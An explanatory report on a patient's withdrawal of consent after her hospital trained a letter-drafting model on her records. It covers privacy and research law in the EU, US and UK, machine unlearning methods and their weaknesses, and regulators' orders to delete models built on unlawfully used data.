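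Retraining also takes time. Hutson and colleagues note that the GDPR gives organisations one month to report what they have done about a request, with up to two more months for complex cases, but sets no specific period for acting on withdrawn consent. They discuss proposals to collect withdrawals and retrain the model every few months or once a year. A quarterly schedule might satisfy a regulator, but an annual one would be harder to defend if the model could reveal the patient's diagnosis in the meantime.

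### Revocation under HIPAA

An American patient can revoke a HIPAA authorization in writing at any time, except to the extent that the hospital has "taken action in reliance thereon" (the rule's wording, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*). Under HHS's *Guidance on HIPAA and Individual Authorization of Uses and Disclosures* (2018), the hospital must then stop disclosing her information based on the authorization and limit its own research use of it. The exception still lets the hospital use information it already has as far as necessary to maintain the integrity of the research, for instance to account for her departure, investigate misconduct or report adverse events.

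An earlier HHS answer, *If a research subject revokes his or her authorization* (2002), also allows the use of her information in an application to market a product. But it bars the hospital from sending researchers any more of her information after she revokes, and from using information for its own research that it had not already gathered by then.

The completed training run was an action in reliance on her authorization, so her withdrawal does not invalidate it. A new research run that includes her letter would be hard to justify, because a study of 40,000 letters does not lose its integrity when one is missing. HIPAA restricts use of the existing model only if its weights contain PHI. If they do, the hospital would have to show that using the model to draft letters every day preserves the integrity of the study. HHS's examples mostly concern record-keeping and reporting, so they give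 this argument little support.

The hospital may not need that argument. HHS confirms that after a revocation, the hospital can still use the information for anything HIPAA allows without authorization, including health care operations. The day after the woman revoked, the hospital could put the same letter into the training set for an operational drafting tool. HIPAA would not prevent this unless the hospital had agreed to restrict such uses.

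Revoking an authorization also doesn't stop a recipient outside HIPAA from using information it already received under that authorization, according to Privacy World's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Issues Updated HIPAA and Research Guidance* (2018). If the hospital had sent the letter to a software company that HIPAA does not cover, only a contract or another law could make the company delete it.

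Even the hospital may not find out that she has revoked her authorization. HHS describes a heart researcher, not covered by HIPAA, who obtains a patient's authorization and shows it to several hospitals. If the patient revokes it by writing only to the researcher, HIPAA does not require the researcher to tell the hospitals, and they may keep sending records until they learn of the revocation. The woman should therefore write to both the researcher and the hospital.

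### Data already collected in US research

Federal research rules allow more than HIPAA does. Under HHS's 2010 *Guidance on Withdrawal of Subject*, still described as the department's general thinking, researchers must stop interacting with a person who leaves a study completely and stop gathering identifiable private information about her, including from her medical records. NIH tells its own researchers that they may still check public records, for example to learn whether she is alive.

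Researchers may keep and analyse the data they have already collected, even if it identifies the woman, as long as the analysis falls within the plan their ethics board approved. If that plan provides for repeated training, the team could apparently train a new model on her letter after she leaves the study. A written HIPAA revocation would probably prevent this, so it protects her more than leaving the study does.

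The guidance is not binding and covers only research that HHS conducts or supports. It allows researchers to destroy a person's data or exclude it from the analysis at her request, and HHS says it does not want to discourage this. A hospital that refuses to remove her letter from the training set therefore can't cite the guidance as its reason.

In trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), data collected before a person withdraws must stay in the trial database for the study to be scientifically valid, according to a 2008 draft from OHRP, the HHS office for the protection of research participants. The University of Utah IRB's *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials* says consent forms cannot offer to remove this data. Under European trial law, according to *Consent Withdrawal*, a chapter in a book on biobanks, withdrawing informed consent similarly does not affect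 what researchers have already done or their use of data they have already obtained, although the GDPR still applies.

This is justified because a new drug would look safer than it is if patients who became ill on it could remove their results. The same reasoning applies to a model's test results, since a drafting tool would look better than it is if patients who received bad letters could delete the evidence. It applies much less to training data, because taking one letter out of training produces a slightly different model, which researchers can test again. Doing so in the middle of a trial would mix results from two products, but the team could wait until the trial ends.

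### The European Health Data Space

Under the European Health Data Space, much of the reuse of health records in the EU will not require patients' consent, but patients will be able to opt out. The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025. Its rules on this secondary use apply from 26 March 2029 to most kinds of data, including discharge letters, and from 26 March 2031 to genetic data, clinical trial data and some others. Researchers and companies will apply to a national body for a permit to use records from many hospitals. A permit can cover training and testing algorithms for health care, including AI systems. Permit holders must work in a secure environment and may take out only non-personal data, so they can export a model only if its weights are anonymous.

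Article 71 lets anyone opt out at any time without giving a reason, and opt back in later. The EDPB cites it as an example of an unconditional right to object. However, countries may override the opt-out for some uses in the public interest, mainly by public bodies. According to Porter and colleagues, the opt-out applies to future secondary use and does not require developers to remove a person's data from models they have already trained. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of tracing and removing one person's contribution after training.

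The opt-out also does not affect existing permits, which can last up to ten years. If a developer receives a permit in June 2029 and the woman opts out in July, the developer may go on training new models on her letter until the permit expires. If the developer had relied on her GDPR consent and she had withdrawn it, the developer would have had to leave her letter out of the next run. The opt-out is therefore weaker than withdrawing consent for projects already under way, but it covers patients whom nobody would have asked for consent.

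### UK Biobank's three options

UK Biobank holds samples, scans and health records from about 500,000 volunteers, who joined between 2006 and 2010. It offers them three ways to withdraw. Under "no further contact", it stops writing to the volunteer but keeps using her data and collecting new information from her health records. Under "no further access", it also stops collecting new information. Under "no further use", it no longer makes her data available to researchers, destroys those of her samples it can trace, and keeps her information only for archiving and audit.

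UK Biobank tells volunteers that it cannot remove their data from completed analyses, even if they choose the strongest withdrawal option. It sends research teams the code numbers of people who have withdrawn so that the teams can exclude those people from later analyses.

UK Biobank devised these options before researchers trained models such as Delphi-2M, which learned from the records of about 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers to predict the risk of more than 1,000 diseases. A trained model fits the description of a completed analysis fairly well. But fine-tuning that model later on new patients' records is a further analysis, and it starts from weights shaped partly by people who have since withdrawn. Removing those people's code numbers from the new dataset does not change the weights.

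The table applies each set of rules to the woman's letter. The UK Biobank row supposes that the letter was part of its collection.

| Rules | Her letter | Next training run | Existing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, consent withdrawn | Erase the training copy unless another ground or the research exception applies | Leave it out, with the same exceptions | Unsettled; another ground needed if they contain her data |
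| HIPAA, authorization revoked | Hospital may keep it | Leave it out of research runs; operational runs may include it | No general duty to change them |
| US research rules | Researchers may keep it | May include it if the approved plan covers this | No duty to change them |
| European Health Data Space, opt-out | Stays in her hospital record | Excluded under new permits, allowed under earlier ones | Unaffected |
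| UK Biobank, "no further use" | Kept only for archiving and audit | Leave it out | Completed analyses stand |

### Whether forward-only withdrawal is enough

Most of these rules make withdrawal *forward-only*, meaning that it affects the records and later training but not the existing model. The usual justification is reliance, since the hospital followed the rules, spent money and built something that helps other patients, 39,999 of whom have not withdrawn. This is a good reason not to punish the hospital for the training run, but a weaker reason to let it use the same weights indefinitely, because it knew from the start that patients could withdraw.

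Researchers also need to be able to check published results, and the EDPB accepts that this may require keeping personal data after a project ends. But checking a result requires only an archived copy of the model, perhaps with the training data, under restricted access. A hospital could keep the old version for other scientists to examine and replace the one doctors use on the wards.

Cost is the most practical objection to doing more, and its weight depends on the model. Porter and colleagues say that retraining can take days or weeks on specialised hardware. For a hospital that only fine-tunes, the computing may take far less. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model with 8 billion weights and letters containing 20 million tokens, one pass needs

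$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{7}) \approx 10^{18}$$

operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about 40 minutes. Staff would spend much longer checking that the new model is safe, including for small groups of patients. If 1% of the 40,000 patients withdrew each year, retraining after each of the 400 withdrawals would be absurd, but four scheduled runs would be manageable. The developer of the base model, which trained on trillions of tokens, has a much stronger argument from cost.

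The main objection to forward-only withdrawal is that a model in daily use is an ongoing activity, unlike a published paper. If 10,000 of the hospital's patients withdrew, a quarter of the letters used to train its model would come from people who no longer wanted to take part, yet a strictly forward-only rule would require no change to the model. Porter and colleagues suggest that when a patient asks for erasure after withdrawing consent, methods that only approximate removal may be inadequate, and the hospital may have to retrain the model fully or retire it.

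If the model reveals nothing about the woman and stays within the purpose she accepted, waiting for the next scheduled version seems fair, since one letter has little effect and the delay is limited. If tests show that the model can reproduce her letter, the hospital should stop using the model or restrict access until it has a replacement. In either case, the hospital has to train the new version from the original base model. Hospitals often save time by continuing to train their existing weights, but this would carry over the letter's effect even if the new training set left the letter out.

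## Removing a patient's influence by machine unlearning

The hospital can keep the woman's letter out of its next model by deleting a file. Removing the letter's effect from the model it already runs is much harder, because training blended that effect with those of 39,999 other letters. Methods that attempt this are called *machine unlearning*. Hospitals have hardly used them. According to Porter and colleagues, the clearest examples of their use are commercial image generators that no longer imitate certain artists, and research projects in which one hospital withdraws its scans from a shared model.

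### What counts as removal

The usual target is the model the hospital would have had if it had never trained on the letter. There is no single such model, because the software shuffles the letters and may also draw some starting weights at random, so two runs on the same 39,999 letters end with slightly different weights. The definition therefore compares probability distributions. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full set of letters, $z$ the woman's letter and $U$ the unlearning procedure. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines unlearning as exact if the output of $U$ has the same probability distribution as $A(D \setminus z)$, the result of training without her letter.

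A looser definition allows a small gap. For every set $S$ of possible models, it requires

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P[\,U(A(D), D, z) \in S\,]}{P[\,A(D \setminus z) \in S\,]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, unlearning can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely than retraining without the patient's records would. Most unlearning methods for large models have no such bound. Their developers instead retrain a model without the records and check whether it behaves like the unlearned one.

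A model can meet this target and still predict some of what the woman's letter said. One that never saw it would still often complete "discharged on" with "metformin", because thousands of other letters contain that phrase. Unlearning that drives this probability to nearly zero has gone too far. It may even expose her, because a letter to which the model assigns a lower probability than any unseen letter stands out as one that somebody asked to remove.

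The hospital must also decide what to remove. Porter and colleagues distinguish removing a whole patient record from removing a single visit, a type of data or a faulty label. A withdrawal of consent normally covers the whole record, including passages that doctors copied from one note into the next.

### Full retraining

The simplest exact method is for the hospital to delete the woman's records from the training set and fine-tune the original base model again. It then has to replace every copy of the old weights, including backups and compressed versions. Because the new model was not trained on her letter, nobody has to estimate the letter's effect.

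Retraining is costly, and the hospital can do it only if it still has the other 39,999 letters, which it may have deleted after training to protect patients' privacy. Porter and colleagues recommend retraining as the default for small models, and for high-risk models if withdrawals are infrequent enough. Splitting the data into shards can make retraining cheaper, but only if the developer does so before the original training.

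### Estimating the effect of one record

Instead of retraining, the hospital could try to calculate where the weights would have ended up without the letter. The standard estimate is the influence-function update:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_z(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the list of current weights, $n$ is the number of training records and $\nabla \ell_z$ is the gradient, or list of slopes, of the loss on the woman's letter. The plus sign means that the weights move towards values that fit her letter less well. The Hessian, $H$, is a table of second derivatives of the average loss over all the records. It measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, makes the step small in directions where moving the weights would greatly affect the fit to the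 other records, and larger where it would barely affect that fit.

Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, which is the average blood sugar of five patients. The average is 7, and the woman, one of the five, has a reading of 11. If the loss for a reading $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$, the gradient for hers is $7 - 11 = -4$ and $H$ is 1. The update gives $7 + \tfrac{1}{5}(-4) = 6.2$, while the true average of the other four is 6. With 40,000 readings and the same gap between hers and the average, the error would be a few billionths. *Validation of Federated Unlearning on Collaborative Prostate Segmentation* (Fraboni, Innocenti and colleagues, 2023) describes a closely related formula that uses only the remaining records, and in this example it gives exactly 6.

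This formula is much harder to apply to a language model. It assumes that training stopped at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, but a neural network's loss has many dips, and a single pass through the letters may not reach the bottom of any of them. The Hessian also has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries for 8 billion weights. Developers therefore have to approximate it, which adds more error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, call such updates impractical for large language models.

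### Running training in reverse

Gradient ascent avoids the Hessian. Fine-tuning moved the weights in the direction that lowered the loss on the letter, so the hospital takes steps in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\, \nabla \ell_z(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The developer chooses the step size $\eta$ and the number of steps. This is cheap, but the loss on a letter can rise without limit, so nothing in the method tells the developer when to stop. Many versions therefore also train on records the model should keep. They minimise

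$$(1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}$$

where the two losses are averages over the kept and the removed records, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the method favours forgetting.

Other methods change the training objective. Negative preference optimization treats the removed text as an answer the model should avoid. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the removed records and match them on the rest. None of these methods guarantees that the result is close to a model retrained without the removed records.

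### Certified removal

A certified method does guarantee that the inequality with $\varepsilon$ holds, often with a small allowance for failure. Typically, the developer applies an update like the influence-function one, proves a limit on how far the result can be from the retrained weights, and adds enough random noise to hide the difference.

Proving that a patient's influence is gone is the difficult part. Such proofs work for models with a bowl-shaped loss, such as a readmission score that uses a dozen facts about a patient. For the deep networks that read scans or draft letters, Porter and colleagues consider certified unlearning largely experimental and unrealistic as a near-term regulatory standard. A hospital might therefore be able to certify unlearning only for its simplest model, which it could easily retrain anyway.

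### Tests on medical scans

Fraboni and colleagues tested removal on a model that outlines the prostate on MRI scans. They divided 266 scans from three public datasets among four simulated centres. Each centre trained the model on its own scans and sent only the resulting weights to a server, which averaged them. The researchers then removed the second centre, the only one whose scans were taken with an internal coil, which changes how the images look.

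Before removal, the overlap between the model's outlines and the reference outlines on the second centre's training scans was 96.3, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | Other centres' test scans | Removed centre's training scans |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 84.7 | 62.2 |
| Further training on the other centres | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Gradient ascent within a limit | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| Subtracting the removed centre's updates | 34.5 | 24.0 |
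| FedEraser, a faster form of retraining | 84.6 | 60.5 |
| IFU, retraining from an earlier saved version | 84.6 | 58.3 |

After further training, the model still performed far better on the removed centre's scans than a model that had never seen them. Subtracting the centre's updates ruined the model for everyone. Only the two methods that repeated much of the training came close to matching a model that had never seen the scans, and they needed between 228 and 298 rounds instead of 500.

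The 84.5 after further training reflects more than memory of individual scans. The original model scored 81.8 on unseen test scans from the second centre, so most of the advantage on the training scans had gone. The general skill of reading images taken with the coil apparently remained. That may be harmless if the only concern is what others can recover about a patient, but it would not satisfy a centre that wanted its contribution removed, because most of it was still there.

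Removal is also easiest to measure when the data come from a centre with unusual scans. *Lethe* (2026), a benchmark for removing one participant's medical images from a shared model, used participants that differed mainly in how much data they had. Even complete retraining without one participant's images barely changed the model's score on them, which went from 0.570 to 0.557 on one dataset and from 0.860 to 0.864 on another, on a scale up to 1. When the model can learn the same things from the other participants' data, its accuracy cannot show whether a participant's influence was removed. The woman's letter is closer to this case because it is one of 40,000 similar letters.

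In *Forget-MI*, Hardan, Taratynova and colleagues used a model that graded fluid in the lungs in four stages from chest X-rays and their written reports. The dataset had 6,742 pairs of images and reports from 1,663 patients. To make it forget a patient, their method shifts the model's internal representations of that patient's image, the report and the two combined away from where the original model placed them. The method keeps other patients' representations in place, and adds a little noise so that the model also forgets near-copies.

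Forget-MI removed 3%, 6% and 10% of the data, always taking all of a patient's examinations together. With 3% removed, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) on the removed patients fell from 0.965 to 0.393. Retraining lowered it to 0.310. Forget-MI clearly changed the model more than several older methods, including SCRUB, which left the score above 0.95.

On new patients, Forget-MI nearly matched the retrained model's AUC (0.625 against 0.626), but its F1 score was only 0.250, compared with 0.362 after retraining. The researchers attribute the lower F1 score to the rarer stages of disease. The claim in the study's summary that performance on new patients matched the retrained model's therefore holds for AUC but not for F1. Forget-MI took up to 5 hours and retraining up to 14, but the time saved is a poor reason to accept a noticeably worse diagnostic model.

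The privacy test in this study is also hard to trust. A membership inference attack scored 1.000 on the original model and 0.571 after Forget-MI removed 3% of the data. On models retrained without the removed patients, it scored 0.000, 0.769 and 0.190 for the three removal sizes. Because the score varies so much on models that never saw those patients, it is weak evidence of whether unlearning has removed their influence. In *A new playbook for patient privacy in the age of foundation models* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, Taratynova says the field will probably need new criteria beyond membership inference.

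### Tests on clinical text

In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) used material much closer to the hospital's letters. They fine-tuned two small medical language models on 39,250 records based on discharge summaries from an American intensive care database, training them to predict which of ten common conditions each patient had. They then removed between 64 and 1,513 records. In some tests, half of the removed patients closely resembled patients who remained.

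In one such test, Sharma and colleagues removed 128 records from the model BioLinkBERT. Plain gradient ascent cut the F1 score on new patients from 0.60 to 0.06. Adding a term for retained patients raised the score to 0.64, and the SCRUB method reached 0.62. They judge SCRUB the best compromise overall.

SCRUB preserved the model's performance, but the results don't show that it removed much of the patients' influence. After SCRUB, the model scored 0.65 on the 128 removed patients, slightly higher than the original model's 0.64, while retraining gave 0.60. The membership test was close to chance even on the original model, apparently because these models kept little about individual patients that the test could detect. A good privacy score after SCRUB therefore isn't evidence that it removed anything.

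In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) used a model with more patient information to remove. They trained Llama 3 8B on 8,820 published patient case notes and on questions about each patient, then tried four methods of removing between 5% and 25% of the patients. When they chose these patients at random, two of the methods left the model almost as good as before at answering questions about them. A third made the model repeat the same token instead of answering, even for patients who were meant to be retained.

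The researchers also held back some questions about each patient. The model answered these poorly from the start, and the two gentler methods barely changed the quality of its answers. Davoudi and colleagues conclude that the methods acted on particular questions rather than on the underlying notes. If the hospital checked only that its model no longer completed the woman's letter, it could wrongly conclude that it had removed her data's influence.

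### Information that comes back

A model can stop producing a piece of text while its weights still contain the information needed to reproduce it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons, the small computing units of a network, that come to suppress the unwanted knowledge during unlearning without erasing it. Ordinary changes to the model can then undo the suppression.

One such change is *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on cheaper computers. A hospital might well do this to run its letter tool on the wards. In a common scheme, the software splits the weights into blocks and rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of a step $\Delta$:

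$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits per weight. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, and unlearning moved another from 0.312 to 0.309. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, and both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values still round differently. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation. Developers keep unlearning changes small to protect the rest of the model, and 4-bit rounding is too coarse to register them.

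Zhang and colleagues measured how compression affects unlearning in models that had learned news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general performance, the models kept on average 21% of what they should have lost. After 4-bit compression they kept 83%, although nobody had attacked them or shown them the text again.

Newer methods withstand compression better. In tests on the same kinds of text, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that its method's scores for remembered material rose by at most 9.4 points after compression, and ended below or close to those of a retrained model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) likewise reports forgetting that largely survives 4-bit storage. Developers can therefore probably solve the compression problem, although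 these results are not from clinical models.

Further training can also bring back text that a model has unlearned. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, took a language model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of the authors. They then trained it on harmless material and asked it for the forgotten names. Training on other facts about the same ten authors did little to restore the names. In one comparison it restored none, while a few steps of training on questions in the same format about different authors brought them back.

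This is a problem for a hospital because discharge letters follow much the same format. If it unlearned the woman's letter in March and fine-tuned the model on new patients' letters in April, the new letters would resemble the material that best revived unlearned text in this experiment. Yoon and colleagues reduced the effect by rewording the text in many ways before unlearning it. The hospital could do the same, and should repeat its tests after every later round of training. A model retrained without her letter would have no suppressed copy to revive.

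### Harm to similar patients

Removing one patient's record can also make the model less accurate for others. Porter and colleagues give the example of a skin model that unlearns one group's melanoma cases and then performs worse for patients with similar skin.

Davoudi and colleagues found that removing the influence of many patients with the same disease could worsen a model's answers about the others with that disease. With the two gentler unlearning methods, performance on questions about the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37 as the number of cancer patients removed rose from 441 to 2,205. Performance on questions about patients with other diseases stayed at 0.90 or above. The researchers warn that deleting records in batches could worsen care for people who never asked for deletion.

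The experiment supports that warning only in part. The questions covered details of particular patients' notes, so a lower score means the model recalled those patients less well, not that it would misdiagnose a new one. The experiment also removed an extreme share of the cancer patients, 2,205 of 2,669. Still, a retrained model would have been trained on the remaining patients' notes and questions as before, so the unlearning methods probably caused much of the loss. A similar loss could occur on a small scale with the woman's rare disorder. If only her letter and her sister's mention it, a method that unlearns hers aggressively may also damage what the model learned from her sister's.

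### Why the weights cannot prove removal

If the hospital tells the woman that it has removed her letter's influence, she may ask for proof. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting the weights could not provide it, because training can produce the same weights with or without a given record.

An average is again the simplest example. Three patients with blood sugars of 6, 7 and 8 have an average of 7. If the patient with the reading of 7 withdraws, the average is still 7, so anyone who sees only the average can't tell whether it includes that patient.

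Each step in training a neural network also uses an average, the average gradient of a batch of letters. Thudi and colleagues show that a developer can often find another batch, without the withdrawn record, whose average gradient is nearly identical. They call this *forging*. Without changing any of the model's weights, a hospital could take its original training log, replace the one batch that contained the woman's letter with such a substitute, and present the result as a run that never used her letter. An auditor who recomputed each step would find small differences, but would have to tolerate them because different computers also give slightly different results.

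Neither the final weights nor a training log is therefore enough to prove unlearning. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is defined by the process, so a developer has to show, under outside scrutiny, that it ran a suitable procedure. One way they suggest is *verifiable computation*, in which software produces a mathematical proof that it carried out a particular calculation.

The woman still has grounds for complaint if a hospital forges a log to show that the same weights could have arisen without her letter. The hospital chooses the substitute batch because it reproduces the step her letter caused, so her letter still determined the weights, even though other letters could have produced them. She does seem to have nothing left to complain about when the same weights arise without her letter by chance, as with the three readings.

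Testing can still expose a failed removal, although passing a test doesn't prove that the removal succeeded. If the model completes her letter far more readily than comparable letters it has never seen, the letter's influence remains, whatever the hospital's log shows. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* accepts that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable, and proposes a statistical criterion that an outsider could check on a model's outputs. That would help with assessing what a model reveals, but it would not establish what the hospital did.

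An independent auditor could watch the hospital retrain the model. The auditor would check the list of training records, confirm that the run started from the original base model, and record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights to compare with the model used on the wards. Porter and colleagues want hospitals to keep what such an audit needs, including a record of which data version went into each model and a log that nobody can edit afterwards. A hospital that rents a model from a vendor cannot inspect the weights, so Porter and colleagues suggest that it demand technical evidence or formal assurances before buying access.

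### Whether approximate removal can satisfy a duty to erase

Even if the woman's right to erasure extends to the weights, regulators have not settled whether an approximate method would satisfy it. Porter and colleagues doubt that such a method is enough after a patient withdraws consent, and they name certified removal as an alternative to fully retraining the model or retiring it. Davoudi and colleagues tested four methods and say that relying on them to meet an erasure request would create a false sense of compliance.

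The argument for approximate unlearning is that the European test for personal data concerns what others could recover from the model, not what influenced its weights. If an approximate method made recovery unlikely enough, the model would arguably contain none of the patient's personal data to erase. Porter and colleagues themselves write that mathematical perfection is not the key question for governance.

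That argument is sound in principle, but current methods rarely produce the evidence it needs. People routinely compress downloaded models or train them further, so a method that fails after either change would not meet the test for a model whose weights are public. It might meet the test for a model that stays on the hospital's server, where the hospital controls every later change and can repeat its checks.

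The hospital can largely avoid the dispute for the letter-drafting model, because retraining the fine-tuned part takes less than an hour of computing. An approximate method would therefore be hard to justify as a permanent solution, but it could serve as a stopgap until the next scheduled version.

### Safety checks after removal

Any method of removal, even exact retraining, produces a different model, and doctors need to know that it is still safe. In the Forget-MI study, the original model had an F1 score of 0.388 on new patients. The models retrained without 3%, 6% and 10% of the data scored 0.362, 0.427 and 0.382. Removing one letter should matter far less, but randomness in training can change a model's answers in individual cases even when its average score hardly changes.

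Porter and colleagues want hospitals to treat unlearning like any other change to a clinical system. The hospital should write down beforehand what it will measure and how large a drop in performance it will accept. They suggest checking how well the model separates sick from healthy patients, whether its predicted risks match actual outcomes, how it performs for important subgroups and, where feasible, whether membership attacks succeed. For letters, the hospital might compare the old and new models on several hundred cases and count wrong medicines and missing diagnoses, with separate counts for patients with diabetes and those with rare diseases. It should then send clinicians a note explaining what changed and why.

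If the new model fails these checks, Porter and colleagues recommend going back to the previous version. After a consent withdrawal, though, the previous version is the one that learned from the woman's letter, so the hospital would be choosing between a model that may be unsafe and one it may have no right to use. It should decide in advance what doctors will do without either. Doctors can write letters themselves if a drafting tool is suspended, but suspending a tool that warns of sepsis would be a much harder decision.

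The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates some clinical software, including some models, as medical devices. Developers normally have to submit a new application before they make a significant change. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a developer describe future changes in its original application, along with the tests it will run and the results it will accept. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

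Removing a patient's influence after they withdraw consent could fit into such a plan. The developer of a model that grades lung fluid on X-rays might state that it will retrain the model every three months without data from patients who have withdrawn, test each version on a fixed set of scans, and release it only if accuracy stays within set limits for every stage of disease. A request to remove an entire hospital's data might exceed the plan and require a new application. A tool that only drafts letters may not count as a medical device, in which case the hospital has to set its own limits.

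Porter and colleagues think the FDA's guidance arguably extends to unlearning, but note that it sets no concrete standard for showing that unlearning worked and left the model safe. A developer could therefore follow its plan exactly and satisfy the FDA that the new model reads X-rays as well as the old one, without giving a patient who withdrew any evidence that her scan's influence had been removed.

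## Orders to delete models built on unlawfully used data

Suppose the hospital relied on the woman's consent as its legal ground but overlooked the words "diabetes research only" and put her letter into the training set for its general drafting tool. She cannot withdraw consent to that use because she never gave it. Regulators in the United States and South Korea have ordered companies to destroy models they built on data they had no right to use, and European regulators can do the same.

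### Why unlawful training differs from withdrawn consent

A hospital that never had permission to use patients' data cannot argue that they allowed the use at the time, as it could if they had consented and later withdrawn consent. Article 17(1)(d) of the GDPR lets people demand erasure of their data simply because an organisation processed it unlawfully. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in March 2024 that a regulator can also order the erasure when the person has not requested it.

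Regulators also want to stop companies from profiting from unlawfully used data. If a company can keep the model and pay a modest fine, breaking the rules may cost less than asking for consent. Rebecca Slaughter, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or any algorithm it develops with them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) describes the same reasoning in an early case where a company had to give up the "fruits of its deception".

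If the woman withdraws valid consent and the hospital still trains its next model on her letter, with no other legal ground, it has used her data unlawfully to build that model, even though its use of the letter for the earlier model was lawful.

### Everalbum, Kurbo and Rite Aid

The FTC first ordered a company to destroy algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from those data. Later orders used similar wording.

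Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the complaint, as summarised by another law firm, Weil (2021), the company told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they opted in, and that it would delete their content when they deactivated their accounts. Both claims were untrue for at least some periods. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete deactivated users' photos and videos, and all face embeddings (numerical descriptions of a face) that it had made without express consent. Within 90 days, it also had to destroy any "Affected Work Product", meaning models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with the improperly used data.

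Everalbum had already closed the app in August 2020 and continued as Paravision, which sells facial recognition. According to Mintz, the company told the FTC in January 2022 that it had deleted the models. This is the clearest evidence of compliance with any of these orders, though it is the company's own account. The order did not stop Paravision from training new models on photos it had a right to use.

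The Justice Department said WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo marketed Kurbo's weight-loss app to children as young as eight and illegally collected their health information. US law requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting such data from children under 13. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million. According to the FTC, they also had to destroy the data they had collected without meeting these requirements, unless parents later agreed to let them keep it.

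The order, which a court approved in March 2022, also covered models. Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the requirement to destroy them within 90 days and confirm this in a sworn statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) adds that the companies could not use or benefit from the children's data in the meantime. The sworn statement goes to the Commission, and there appears to be no public account of which models, if any, the companies destroyed.

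The FTC's case against Rite Aid concerned careless use more than missing consent. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain used facial recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and that the software wrongly flagged thousands of customers, whom staff then followed, searched or accused. Its December 2023 order banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy proceedings when the order was issued, and it closed its last stores in October 2025. It does not appear to have publicly confirmed that the algorithms were deleted.

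The words "in whole or in part" make these orders unusually helpful to someone like the woman, because nobody has to show that her letter can be recovered from the weights or that it noticeably changed them. If the hospital used the letter in training, the model would fall within the definition. But the FTC negotiated this wording in cases where a breach affected many people, and no court has decided whether a single record would justify destroying a model.

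### Fewer deletion orders since 2025

The FTC has since become reluctant to demand that models be destroyed. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over nearly three million user photos. According to the FTC, OkCupid had given the photos to an outside company, contrary to its own privacy policy and without contractual limits on their use. The company, Clarifai, wanted the photos in 2014 to train facial recognition models.

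The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but does not require anyone to delete the photos or the models. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted both anyway. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and later told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted the models. It did not tell Reuters how many models there were or how long it had used them.

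The case resembles one in which a hospital breaks its promises by sending letters to a vendor. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the settlement bound only the companies that had supplied the photos. A similar settlement with the hospital would leave the vendor free to keep its model unless a contract or another law prohibited it.

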